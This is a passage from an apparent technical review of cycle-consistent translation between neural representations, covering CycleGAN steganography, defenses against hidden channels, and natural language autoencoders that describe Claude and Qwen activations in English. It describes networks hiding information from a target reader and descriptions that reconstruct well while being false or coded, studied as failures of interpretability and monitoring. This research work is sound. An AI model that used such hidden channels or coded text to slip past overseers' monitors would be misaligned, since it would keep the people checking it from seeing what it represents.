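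The translation as trained was wrong, since the decoded joints were about half a metre from where they belonged. But the codes still held most of the information needed for a better translation, in coordinates that the other format's output stage could not use. A rotated code is therefore not evidence that the network failed to represent the movements. Likewise, a swap between dogs and cats is not evidence that the network failed to represent the animals, and one labelled animal would be enough to repair it. A rotation in many dimensions takes more matched examples to repair than a swap of two states.

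The experiment also does not show both premises holding while the conclusion fails. The network had no discriminator to make its translated movements look real. A simple classifier could tell which format a code came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, and by one measure the two distributions of codes were about four times further apart with the cycle loss than without it. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find matched distributions with a wrong correspondence.

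They construct a mathematical case in which wrong translations return perfectly. Each format $i$ encodes a normally distributed input $x$ as $aP_i x$ plus a little noise, where $P_i$ reorders the entries or flips their signs and $a$ is slightly below 1. Its decoder undoes the scaling and $P_i$. The codes of both formats then have exactly the same distribution, and no training loss depends on the choice of $P_1$ and $P_2$. But translating from format 1 to format 2 gives $P_2^{\top}P_1 x$, which is wrong unless the two matrices are equal. For example, if only $P_1$ flips the sign of the first entry, every translation gets that sign wrong.

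Matched movements remove this freedom because they specify which codes belong together. Training with 16 of them gave 62–76% direct retrieval, and training with 256 gave 94–95%. Using the pairs during training worked better than using them afterwards. Training on 64 matched movements reached 88–90%, while training a network without pairs or the cycle loss and then fitting a rotation to the same 64 reached 62–70%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training used each pair many times.

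### Matching labelled subgroups

Labels can rule out wrong correspondences even when no individual inputs are paired. Shrestha and colleagues describe a method that Shrestha and Fu introduced in 2024, in which every vector on both sides has a label and the translator must match the distribution of each labelled group separately. Any remaining rearrangement must preserve all of these distributions at once.

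In the swap example, labelling the animals is enough to rule out $f'$, because it sends the dogs to B's cats. For brightness, suppose half of the photographs are outdoors and half are indoors, and that brightness follows a bell curve centred on 6 for the outdoor group and an equally wide one centred on 4 for the indoor group. Reflecting about 5 preserves the distribution of the whole collection but exchanges the two groups. Reflecting about 6 preserves the outdoor group's distribution but moves the centre of the indoor group to 8. The only smooth rearrangement that preserves both groups' distributions leaves every value in place, so the two labels rule out every wrong smooth translation.

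The groups have to overlap for this to work. If dogs and cats occupy separate regions of A's space, a translator can exchange one dog with another while keeping both groups intact. Labels such as breed, size or color would rule out more of these exchanges, but someone would have to supply them for every vector in both collections. The owner of a leaked database might have them, but an attacker usually wouldn't.

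### One anchor pair

Shrestha and colleagues replace the labels with a single matched example, $a(s_0)$ and $b(s_0)$, called an *anchor pair*. They also assume that the correct translation $f^*$ is smooth, invertible and *structurally sparse*. Structural sparsity means that for each entry of A's vector, there is a set of entries in B's vector that all depend on it and have no other influence in common.

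For example, suppose $b_1$ depends on $a_1$ and $a_2$, $b_2$ depends on $a_2$ and $a_3$, and $b_3$ depends on $a_1$ and $a_3$. Then $b_1$ and $b_3$ share only the influence $a_1$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ share only $a_2$, and $b_2$ and $b_3$ share only $a_3$, so the condition holds. It would fail if all three entries of B depended on all three entries of A.

A further technical condition requires these dependencies to vary enough from input to input. By the theorem, under these assumptions, $f^*$ has the fewest dependencies between entries of all invertible translators that match B's distribution and translate the anchor correctly. This holds with probability one over the random choice of the anchor.

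The proof narrows down the candidates in three steps:

1. An earlier theorem about sparse functions shows that a translator with the fewest dependencies can differ from $f^*$ only by reordering A's entries and applying a separate invertible function to each.
2. Matching the distributions leaves at most two smooth choices for each of those functions, one rising and one falling. With $D$ entries there are at most $2^D \cdot D!$ candidates, or 48 when $D = 3$.
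3. A wrong candidate translates the anchor correctly only by coincidence. Reversing an entry, for instance, leaves only its median in place, and a randomly chosen anchor has probability zero of lying exactly there. Because the number of candidates is finite, one anchor excludes all the wrong ones.

The main test was to translate handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. The error below is the root-mean-square difference between the translated image and the correct one. All four versions matched distributions and used a second network to encourage invertibility.

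| Added to training | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| One anchor | 0.65 |
| Sparsity and one anchor | 0.20 |

Neither addition helped on its own, as the theory would suggest. CycleGAN had an error of 0.60, and the method with labelled subgroups, which used the identity of every digit, had 0.35. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the training with five different anchors, the average error was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the choice of anchor made some difference but did not determine whether the method worked.

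A quarter turn is an ideal case for this theorem because each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel. Translating outlines into photographs of rotated shoes is harder. The perceptual difference (lower is better) was 0.40 with one anchor and 0.32 with ten, compared with 0.65 for CycleGAN and 0.29 with labelled subgroups. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for extra anchors to imperfect training and to data that only roughly satisfy the assumptions. They also tested translation between two kinds of single-cell measurement, where an anchor again helped substantially only when combined with the sparsity term.

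### Do network activations meet the assumptions?

The sparsity condition holds perfectly in one simple case, where B is a copy of A with its neurons renumbered and rescaled, so each entry of B depends on one entry of A. It might also hold approximately between the features of two sparse autoencoders, if most features in one correspond to a few in the other. This would need testing, because Dhimoila and colleagues found no correspondence between the features of separately trained autoencoders until they used matched pairs.

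Embeddings that differ by a general rotation don't meet the condition. Each entry of the rotated vector usually depends on every entry of the original, so no group of entries has just one influence in common. The technical condition fails too, because the dependencies in a linear map are the same for every input. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the orthogonal matrix that Gupta and colleagues found between CLIP-like models, unless that matrix does little more than reorder entries. Shrestha and colleagues list local image transformations, gene-expression data and language translation as better candidates, and say that other structural conditions could replace sparsity.

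This gap can lead to real mistakes. Suppose A's vectors form a perfectly round cloud in three dimensions, and B's are a rotated copy. One anchor fixes a single direction, but the cloud can still turn by any angle around that direction without moving the anchor or changing the distribution. In 768 dimensions, it would take 768 anchors in independent directions to determine an orthogonal matrix. Real embeddings are far from round, which is presumably why mini-vec2vec could find nearly correct matrices without any anchors. For such models, the assumption of a nearly rigid map and the uneven shape of the cloud narrow down the possible maps, as sparsity does in the theorem.

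Invertibility is doubtful as well. If A distinguishes dogs from wolves and B doesn't, no invertible $f^*$ exists. The theorem also assumes that vectors on both sides have the same length and that the anchor matches exactly.

Even a small mismatch between the two networks' vectors makes a single anchor less informative. Suppose each of 768 entries follows a bell curve. In a typical anchor, about 31 entries are within 0.05 standard deviations of their mean, and reversing one of these would move it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the vectors agree only to about that precision, it's impossible to tell from the anchor whether those entries should be reversed. With three independent anchors, the expected number of entries this close to the mean in all three is only about 0.05.

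## Information hidden where the target network does not look

A matched pair exposes a wrong correspondence because the translation of $a(s)$ lands far from $b(s)$. A *hidden channel* is harder to detect. It is a part of the translated representation that the return translator uses but the target network's ordinary reader does not. The ordinary reader is whatever normally uses B's vectors, such as B's later layers or a search engine. The part it uses may be correct but incomplete, while a faint signal carries the missing detail to the return translator. A good round trip then proves that the translation contains the detail, but not that B can use it.

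### Photographs recovered from plain maps

The best-known example comes from images. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 street maps to translate between the two. (Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One photograph from outside the training set showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid gray there, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had the same dots in the same places. Chu and colleagues saw details reappear like this with nearly every aerial photograph, and also when they trained on other kinds of images.

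To find the signal, they increased the contrast within each small neighborhood of the map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank. A real map given the same treatment did not show this texture.

They then added random noise to the generated maps before translating them back, and measured the average change in 50 reconstructed photographs. The change was near its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine texture rather than the visible streets and buildings.

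Chu and colleagues also tested how the texture encodes details. They made two copies of a photograph, pasted a tree onto a different part of a grass field in each, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the map of the original photograph, the reconstruction contained both trees. Adding one change to the map of a different photograph did not reliably produce a tree, so the encoding depends partly on the rest of the picture.

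They could also start from almost any map and find a barely visible adjustment that made the return network produce a photograph of their choice. The necessary adjustment became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the return network was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while the outward network was learning to produce them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, describes the case as a form of collusion between networks.

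### Why the cycle loss rewards this

A map omits the color of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs share one correct map. If $f$ gave all of them exactly the same map, $g$ could not reconstruct each photograph, and the cycle loss could fall only so far. To reduce it further, $f$ has to produce different outputs for these photographs. The adversarial loss penalizes only differences that the discriminator can detect, so both losses are low when the differences are too faint for the discriminator but strong enough for $g$ to use in reconstruction.

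An image has plenty of room for a hidden signal. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and changing each by at most one level out of 256 can store one bit per number. That adds up to about 25 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

### A faint coordinate

The same thing can happen with vectors of two numbers. Suppose the entries of A's vectors are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and that B's reader uses only the first entry of B's vectors. Let

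$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; 0.01\,x_2), \qquad g(y_1, y_2) = (y_1,\; y_2/0.01).$$

The vector $(3, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0.02)$ and returns as $(3, 2)$. The round trip is exact for every vector, but B's reader gets no information from $x_2$.

Now add independent noise $n_1$ and $n_2$, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the translation before its return. The result is

$$g(x_1 + n_1,\; 0.01\,x_2 + n_2) = (x_1 + n_1,\; x_2 + 100\,n_2).$$

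After the round trip, the first entry has a mean squared error of 0.0001, so its fraction of variance explained is still 0.9999. The second has a mean squared error of 1, equal to its variance, so its fraction of variance explained falls from 1 to 0. The noise barely affects B's reader, because the reader's input has changed by only about 0.01.

Several earlier checks miss this channel. Suppose B's own vector for the same input is $(x_1, e)$, where $e$ is random noise independent of $x_2$ and also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The translations then have the same distribution as B's own vectors, so no discriminator can tell them apart. The correspondence also looks excellent, because translations differ from B's own vectors only in the second entry. The mean squared error is 0.0002, and the fraction of variance explained is 0.9998. Refitting the return map would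 only confirm that $f$ has kept all the information.

Matched pairs do reveal the channel if one applies $g$ to B's own vectors. Here $g(b(s)) = (x_1, 100e)$, and $100e$ is unrelated to $x_2$. Since $g$ recovers $x_2$ from the translation but not from B's own vector for the same input, $f$ must have added a signal that B doesn't normally carry. If B's own vectors did contain $0.01\,x_2$, then $g$ would recover $x_2$ from both, and $x_2$ would be a genuine but faint part of B's representation.

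### Damaging the translation before its return

The noise calculation suggests a test that needs no pairs. The test is to add increasing amounts of noise to the translations and measure both the round-trip error and the output of B's reader at each level. If the round trip fails at a noise level that barely changes the reader's output, $g$ probably depends on something the reader does not use. The reader's output is needed for comparison because B may store some facts faintly and have a reader that amplifies them. Noise would then change the reader's output too, and the failed round trip would not indicate a hidden channel.

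The noise has to suit the scale of B's vectors. A vector of length 1 with 768 entries has a typical entry of about 0.036, so adding noise of 0.01 to every entry is a noticeable change that lowers the cosine similarity with the original to about 0.96.

Another kind of damage is rounding. Rounding both entries to the nearest tenth changes $x_1$ by at most 0.05 but turns the 0.02 in the example into 0, so the translation back gives 0 instead of 2. Filtering removes whole components, usually the finest textures in images. For vectors, it could remove the directions in which B's own vectors barely vary.

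No single kind of damage detects every hidden signal. Suppose B's vectors had a hundred entries that its reader ignored, and $f$ wrote $0.01\,x_2$ into each of them. By averaging the hundred copies, $g$ could reduce the effect of the noise tenfold and recover 99% of the variance of $x_2$. Rounding to the nearest tenth would still erase the signal, because it would turn every copy into 0.

A hidden channel can also be strong. If one of B's entries normally varies a great deal but B's reader doesn't use it, $f$ can store $x_2$ there at full strength, and the detail will survive noise and rounding. To detect this, one can pick a property, such as whether the animal is a wolf, and compare whether A's reader recovers it from $g(f(x))$ with whether B's reader recovers it from $f(x)$. The comparison should use B's existing reader, because a new classifier trained on the translations could learn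 to read the hidden signal.

### Training with noise

Adding noise between the translators during training makes a faint signal less useful, but $f$ can compensate by strengthening it. If $f$ stores $\delta x_2$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best return map loses a share

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of the variance of $x_2$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a signal of $\delta = 0.01$ loses half, while $\delta = 0.1$ loses only 1%. Noise therefore works as a defense only if the stronger signal is one that the discriminator can detect and penalize.

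*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested this defense and another called a guess loss. The guess loss adds a discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and predicts which is the reconstruction. This penalizes differences that an ordinary discriminator might not detect, because it never compares two images with the same content.

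The experiments used video game frames, which the network translated into maps that label each pixel as road, car, tree and so on, and also aerial photographs with street maps. One test for hidden information rounded every color in the translation to the nearest color that real maps use and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The other added noise and measured how much the reconstruction changed. Lower scores are better on both tests, while higher scores are better for overlap with the true regions.

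| Images | Training | Overlap | Rise in error after rounding | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 |
| Game frames | With noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 |
| Game frames | With guess loss | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs | CycleGAN | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs | With guess loss | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |

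Both defenses considerably reduced the hidden information in the game frames, but the translations improved only a little. A network trained on matched pairs reached an overlap of 0.337 on the same frames. Part of the reduction in hidden information may have come from the lower weight that the versions with defenses gave to the cycle loss on these images. On the aerial photographs, the rounding score fell by about half or more but sensitivity to noise hardly changed, so the two tests can give different pictures of how much of a channel remains. With the guess loss, it was still possible to hide road markings.

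A translator can have a low score for hidden information and still translate badly. MUNIT with a cycle loss had the lowest rounding score on the game frames, 2.5, but its overlap was only 0.084. A hidden channel can also accompany a visibly wrong translation as well as an incomplete one. In one frame, the ordinary CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, and the return network still reconstructed the car perfectly.

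Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of hidden information when they translated between videos of two computer-generated actors, where every frame had exactly one correct counterpart. Training with noise cut the sensitivity to noise from 6.5 to 1.1 and the squared error of the translation from 32.5 to 22.2. So a difference in detail between the two sides makes hidden information more likely but isn't always necessary.

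The benefit of noise was clearer when the training data also included correct labels. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, trained a network to label street scenes from matched examples and added a cycle loss. They damaged the predicted labels with rounding or Gaussian noise before translating them back into images. In the best version, the average overlap between predicted and correct labels was 5.7 percentage points higher than in the same system without noise, and 4.9 points higher than in a network trained without any cycle. Without noise, the cycle lowered the overlap by 0.8 points.

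### Filtering images of cells

*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) used a CycleGAN to turn masks of random ellipses into artificial microscope images of cell nuclei. Each mask marked where the nuclei should be, so the pairs could be used to train a program to find nuclei. In a severe case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, but the return network recovered the original mask, which was full of nuclei, almost perfectly. A program trained on such pairs would learn from labels for nuclei that aren't in the image.

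To fix this, they removed the finest half of the spatial frequencies from each generated image before translating it back. They applied the filter only when computing the cycle loss, so the discriminator still received the complete image. They compared the filter with Gaussian noise and with a separate denoising network. For each method, they made three artificial data sets, trained the nucleus finder on them, and tested it on real images. The F1 scores below combine the share of reported nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei that the finder detected. The last column requires a closer match in shape.

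| CycleGAN training | F1 (%), overlap of at least 0.5 | F1 (%), overlap of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

Noise appeared to remove the hidden signal, but Utz and colleagues think it made training unstable, which would explain the large spread. The denoising network left some of the signal, since nuclei missing from the image still reappeared in the mask. On a second, more uniform collection, where there was less hidden information, the filter improved the ordinary F1 score by only 2 points at the looser threshold.

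The filter stopped the round trip from concealing the mismatch between the generated images and the original masks, but did not correct it. The reconstructed masks now matched the images, so Utz and colleagues used them as the labels and discarded the originals. The filter also removes real fine detail, such as small bright spots inside nuclei. They considered this acceptable because a mask doesn't need that detail, but it would be a serious problem if the detail mattered.

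### Defenses that failed on faces

Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, studied networks that change one feature of a face, for example by adding glasses. Wrinkles and moles vanished from the edited picture but reappeared when the network removed the glasses. When the researchers asked for a different change, the network still tended to return the original face, which suggests that it was relying on a signal hidden in the edited picture and ignoring the instruction.

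They tried flipping the edited image horizontally, changing its colors, and rotating, shifting and rescaling it before it was translated back, but none of these changes stopped the network from hiding information. A likely reason is that the changes are nearly reversible. For example, flipping the image also flips the hidden signal, and because the training target was flipped too, the network could still use the signal.

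Gao and colleagues report that random noise helped somewhat, but the images still lacked detail. To measure the problem, they ran a face through the network with no change requested, ran the output through again in the same way, and compared the two outputs. The difference was largest with noise, at 0.122, compared with 0.059 to 0.078 with the other alterations and 0.021 with their own system. Their system passes fine detail directly to the last stages of the network and uses a second discriminator to check whether the output contains realistic fine detail.

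That solution suits face editing because wrinkles belong in the edited picture, but a street map has no proper place for dots on a roof. For such cases, Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel that could carry the missing information openly, much like the extra code of Almahairi and colleagues.

### Evidence from embedding translators

These defenses were all developed for images, where there are natural ways to round colors or remove fine textures. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test for a hidden channel in a translator between embeddings. Such a channel could form in vec2vec, because it combines a cycle loss with discriminators and flexible networks, and some of the embedding models it translates between probably encode details that others omit.

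Jha and colleagues tested whether tools that weren't trained on vec2vec's translations can use them. They translated embeddings of tweets from Granite to GTE and looked for the closest of 19 topic names, which they had encoded with GTE. The closest topic was correct for 32% of tweets, compared with 9% without translation and 34% when GTE encoded the tweets directly. They also used an existing program that writes text from embeddings. With some pairs of models, a language model judged that the program's output revealed information about as many as 80% of 50 corporate emails. Much of the content is therefore available to such tools. The tests don't measure whether vec2vec's return translator recovers more than these tools do, which would indicate a hidden channel.

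The question matters most for the medical records, where translations often failed to identify the right patient. If the round trip still returned each patient's vector accurately, a hidden channel would be one possible explanation. Adding noise to the translations before translating them back would help check for this, and requires only the trained translators and a collection of A's vectors.

Orthogonal translators such as mini-vec2vec are less prone to this problem. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so it can't shrink a detail to a hundredth of its size, and its transpose can't amplify noise on the way back. But the translator can still place a detail at full strength in a direction that B's reader doesn't use.

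*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) adds noise to embeddings from audio, text and image models before mapping them into a shared space. With noise equal to a tenth of each entry's usual variation, one alignment method, GPA, placed the right match first in 37.2% of cases, compared with 37.3% without noise. The mapped vectors also moved about as far as expected if the mapping did not amplify the noise. Because the noise comes before the mapping, the experiment shows that the outward translation is stable. Detecting a hidden channel requires adding noise after the outward translation and before the return.

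## Round trips through written descriptions

A translation written in English seems easier to check than a vector because people can read it. A *natural language autoencoder* translates a network's activations into English and back. One language model, the *verbalizer*, writes a description of an activation, and a second, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 to find out what Claude models represent but don't express in their output. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

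The verbalizer is $f$ and the reconstructor is $g$, with text in place of B's vectors. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim f(a(s))}\,\lVert g(z) - a(s)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is a description that the verbalizer samples. This is only the first half of the cycle loss. The other half would start from a text, and Chalnev points out that no existing text resembles descriptions of activations.

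There is also no $b(s)$, because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. The closest substitute for correspondence is whether the description is true. Checking that it is true of the input text is easy, but checking that it is true of what the network represents and computes usually isn't.

### Training the two models

Both models start as copies of the network under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token (a word or piece of a word), and then generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1.

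Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its answers were guesses. The verbalizer then learned to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. After the warm start alone, the fraction of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4.

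The main training repeats three steps:

1. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. In the regression step, the reconstructor's weights change slightly to reduce its squared error on these descriptions.
3. In the reinforcement learning step, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and the error can't pass back through them to its weights as it would through a vector. Each description gets a reward equal to minus its squared error. If four descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

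Nothing in this reward requires readable English. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version $f_0$ of the verbalizer:

$$-\lVert g(z) - a(s)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(a(s)) \,\Vert\, f_0(a(s))\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if both versions assign the same probability to every word, and it grows as the new version gives more probability to words that were unlikely under the old one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses the same method, with $\beta = 0.01$ and the warm-started verbalizer as $f_0$. Chalnev measures the divergence from the original language model instead. The warm start also helps keep the text readable, since some of Anthropic's early runs without it drifted into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising.

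The finished systems explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, raising this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs.

### What survives in the text

Chalnev trained his version on Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than Claude, and limited descriptions to 128 tokens. He warm-started it on questions with known answers and on predicting nearby words. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the original was the closest match to its reconstruction 95.7% of the time.

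The descriptions were much less accurate than that figure suggests. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also compared the descriptions with *probes*, simple linear classifiers trained directly on the activations. A second language model read each description and answered the same question as the probe.

| Question | Probe | Description |
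|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is its sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no question about its language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe found the first digit in the activation every time, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it. Anyone who relies on the text loses these distinctions. The verbalizer can also add information. If it recognizes a math problem from the activation, it may solve the problem while writing, and a reader can't tell whether the network had already done so.

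Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. They built five tests around facts they expected the activations to contain, and all five scores rose during training for three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer did best on four of the five tests, although its reconstructions explained less variance than those for the other two models. The researchers note that a language model reading the original input would probably do well on all five, so the tests mainly show progress within a training run.

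The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the network's behavior. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed an activation from both the original and edited descriptions. They then scaled the difference between the two reconstructions and added it to the model's own activation.

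About half the attempts succeeded. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although some completions were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The edit is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description corresponds to something the model uses, but not that the rest of the description is accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the verbalizer also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

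### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers tested how much the result depends on Claude's summaries in the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries. They trained with 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used in its own run.

They first added the same sentence to every summary, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the reinforcement learning stage. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. When training ended after 780 iterations, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned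 Carthage, and neither praised it.

The likely reason is the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every input gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and takes up space that more useful words could fill.

For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, the researchers collected descriptions of activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and judged whether each was true of the input, allowing partial credit.

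| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with almost the same round-trip error, although one made true claims about eleven times as often as the other. Variance explained alone would therefore give little reason to prefer the system whose claims were more often true. With the ordinary summaries, reconstruction improved while the descriptions became less true.

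The warm start therefore partly fills the role that matched pairs have for embedding translators, because it sets which words go with which activations. Later training removed the references to Carthage because they didn't help reconstruction, but it may keep false statements that do.

The experiment is limited by its use of a small, fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an automated judge to score the claims. The judge gave zero to nonsensical claims, so part of the fall from 21% to 7.6% may come from worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined during training while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The judge also checked claims against the input text rather than the network's computation, so if the network misread a text, an accurate description of that misreading would count as false. Such cases can hardly explain a rate of 0.7%, but the experiment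 did not directly measure how well the descriptions explain the network.

### Why false descriptions return so well

The researchers behind the August experiment suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true details carry most of the information. The last paragraph of a description usually concerns the final token of the input, and Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even when told to make everything else false. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, but deleting the other two makes little difference. When the August researchers used only the last paragraph of each summary for the warm start, the variance explained still reached 0.67.

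A result from Bazzani and Mossing fits this explanation. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the input text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder that used activations from 12 consecutive positions. A description that identified the last few words could therefore allow a fairly good reconstruction, even if it was wrong about the rest of the text.

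The second explanation is that the false claims vary with the input in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns the pattern. Suppose that a text's final word accounts for 70% of the variance in activations and its topic, which is independent of the final word, accounts for the other 30%. Half the texts are about dogs and half are about cooking. One verbalizer always gives the right word but chooses the topic at random. The best reconstructor for it ignores the topic and explains 70% of the variance. Another verbalizer also gives the right word but always writes "cooking" for texts about dogs and "dogs" for texts about cooking. A reconstructor that has learned to reverse these labels explains all of the variance, even though every statement about the topic is false.

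The randomly chosen topic is an invented distinction, which the round trip does not rule out. The reversed topic is a code that preserves the distinction between the two kinds of text but gives each the wrong name, like the earlier swap between dogs and cats.

Changing a single claim can show whether a false detail is tolerated or used as a code. If the reconstruction stays the same, it did not depend on the claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B this way. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they depended on only about 2% of the claims. The true share may be higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, which suggests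 that many of the details were never in the activation. Most false details in this system are therefore probably tolerated rather than used as a code.

Codes did appear when Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct content was known exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. This replacement applies to text the earlier test that used a return translator from a separate training run.

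Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for coded text by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French, and then reconstructing the activations. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused a much larger drop, but those changes also remove information. The tests are good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order, which would be the nearest equivalent of the faint textures in CycleGAN's street maps. However, they would not detect the reversed topics, because translating the false statement "this text is about cooking" into French leaves it false and equally useful to the reconstructor.

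Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared two tasks that a description might help with, identifying which activation it belongs to and telling a true account of that activation from a false one. He gave the reconstructor of a released system several descriptions and checked which one produced the reconstruction closest to the original activation. The correct description produced a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions with one claim changed, it did so only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

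The second test assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the changed claim was already false, neither version was true, so some of the failures may be weak evidence about whether the reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones. But the contrast with the first test is large, and a reconstructor that detects only small differences between nearly identical texts would produce it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the corresponding philosophical argument that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation but wrongly explain what it does.

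### Reading for themes

The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, say that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be faithful. They recommend looking for themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and checking important findings by other methods.

Their study of false claims supports this advice. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims against the input texts. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. This system explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either system in the August experiment, but its claims were true far more often. The models and judges differed, so the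 comparison is only suggestive.

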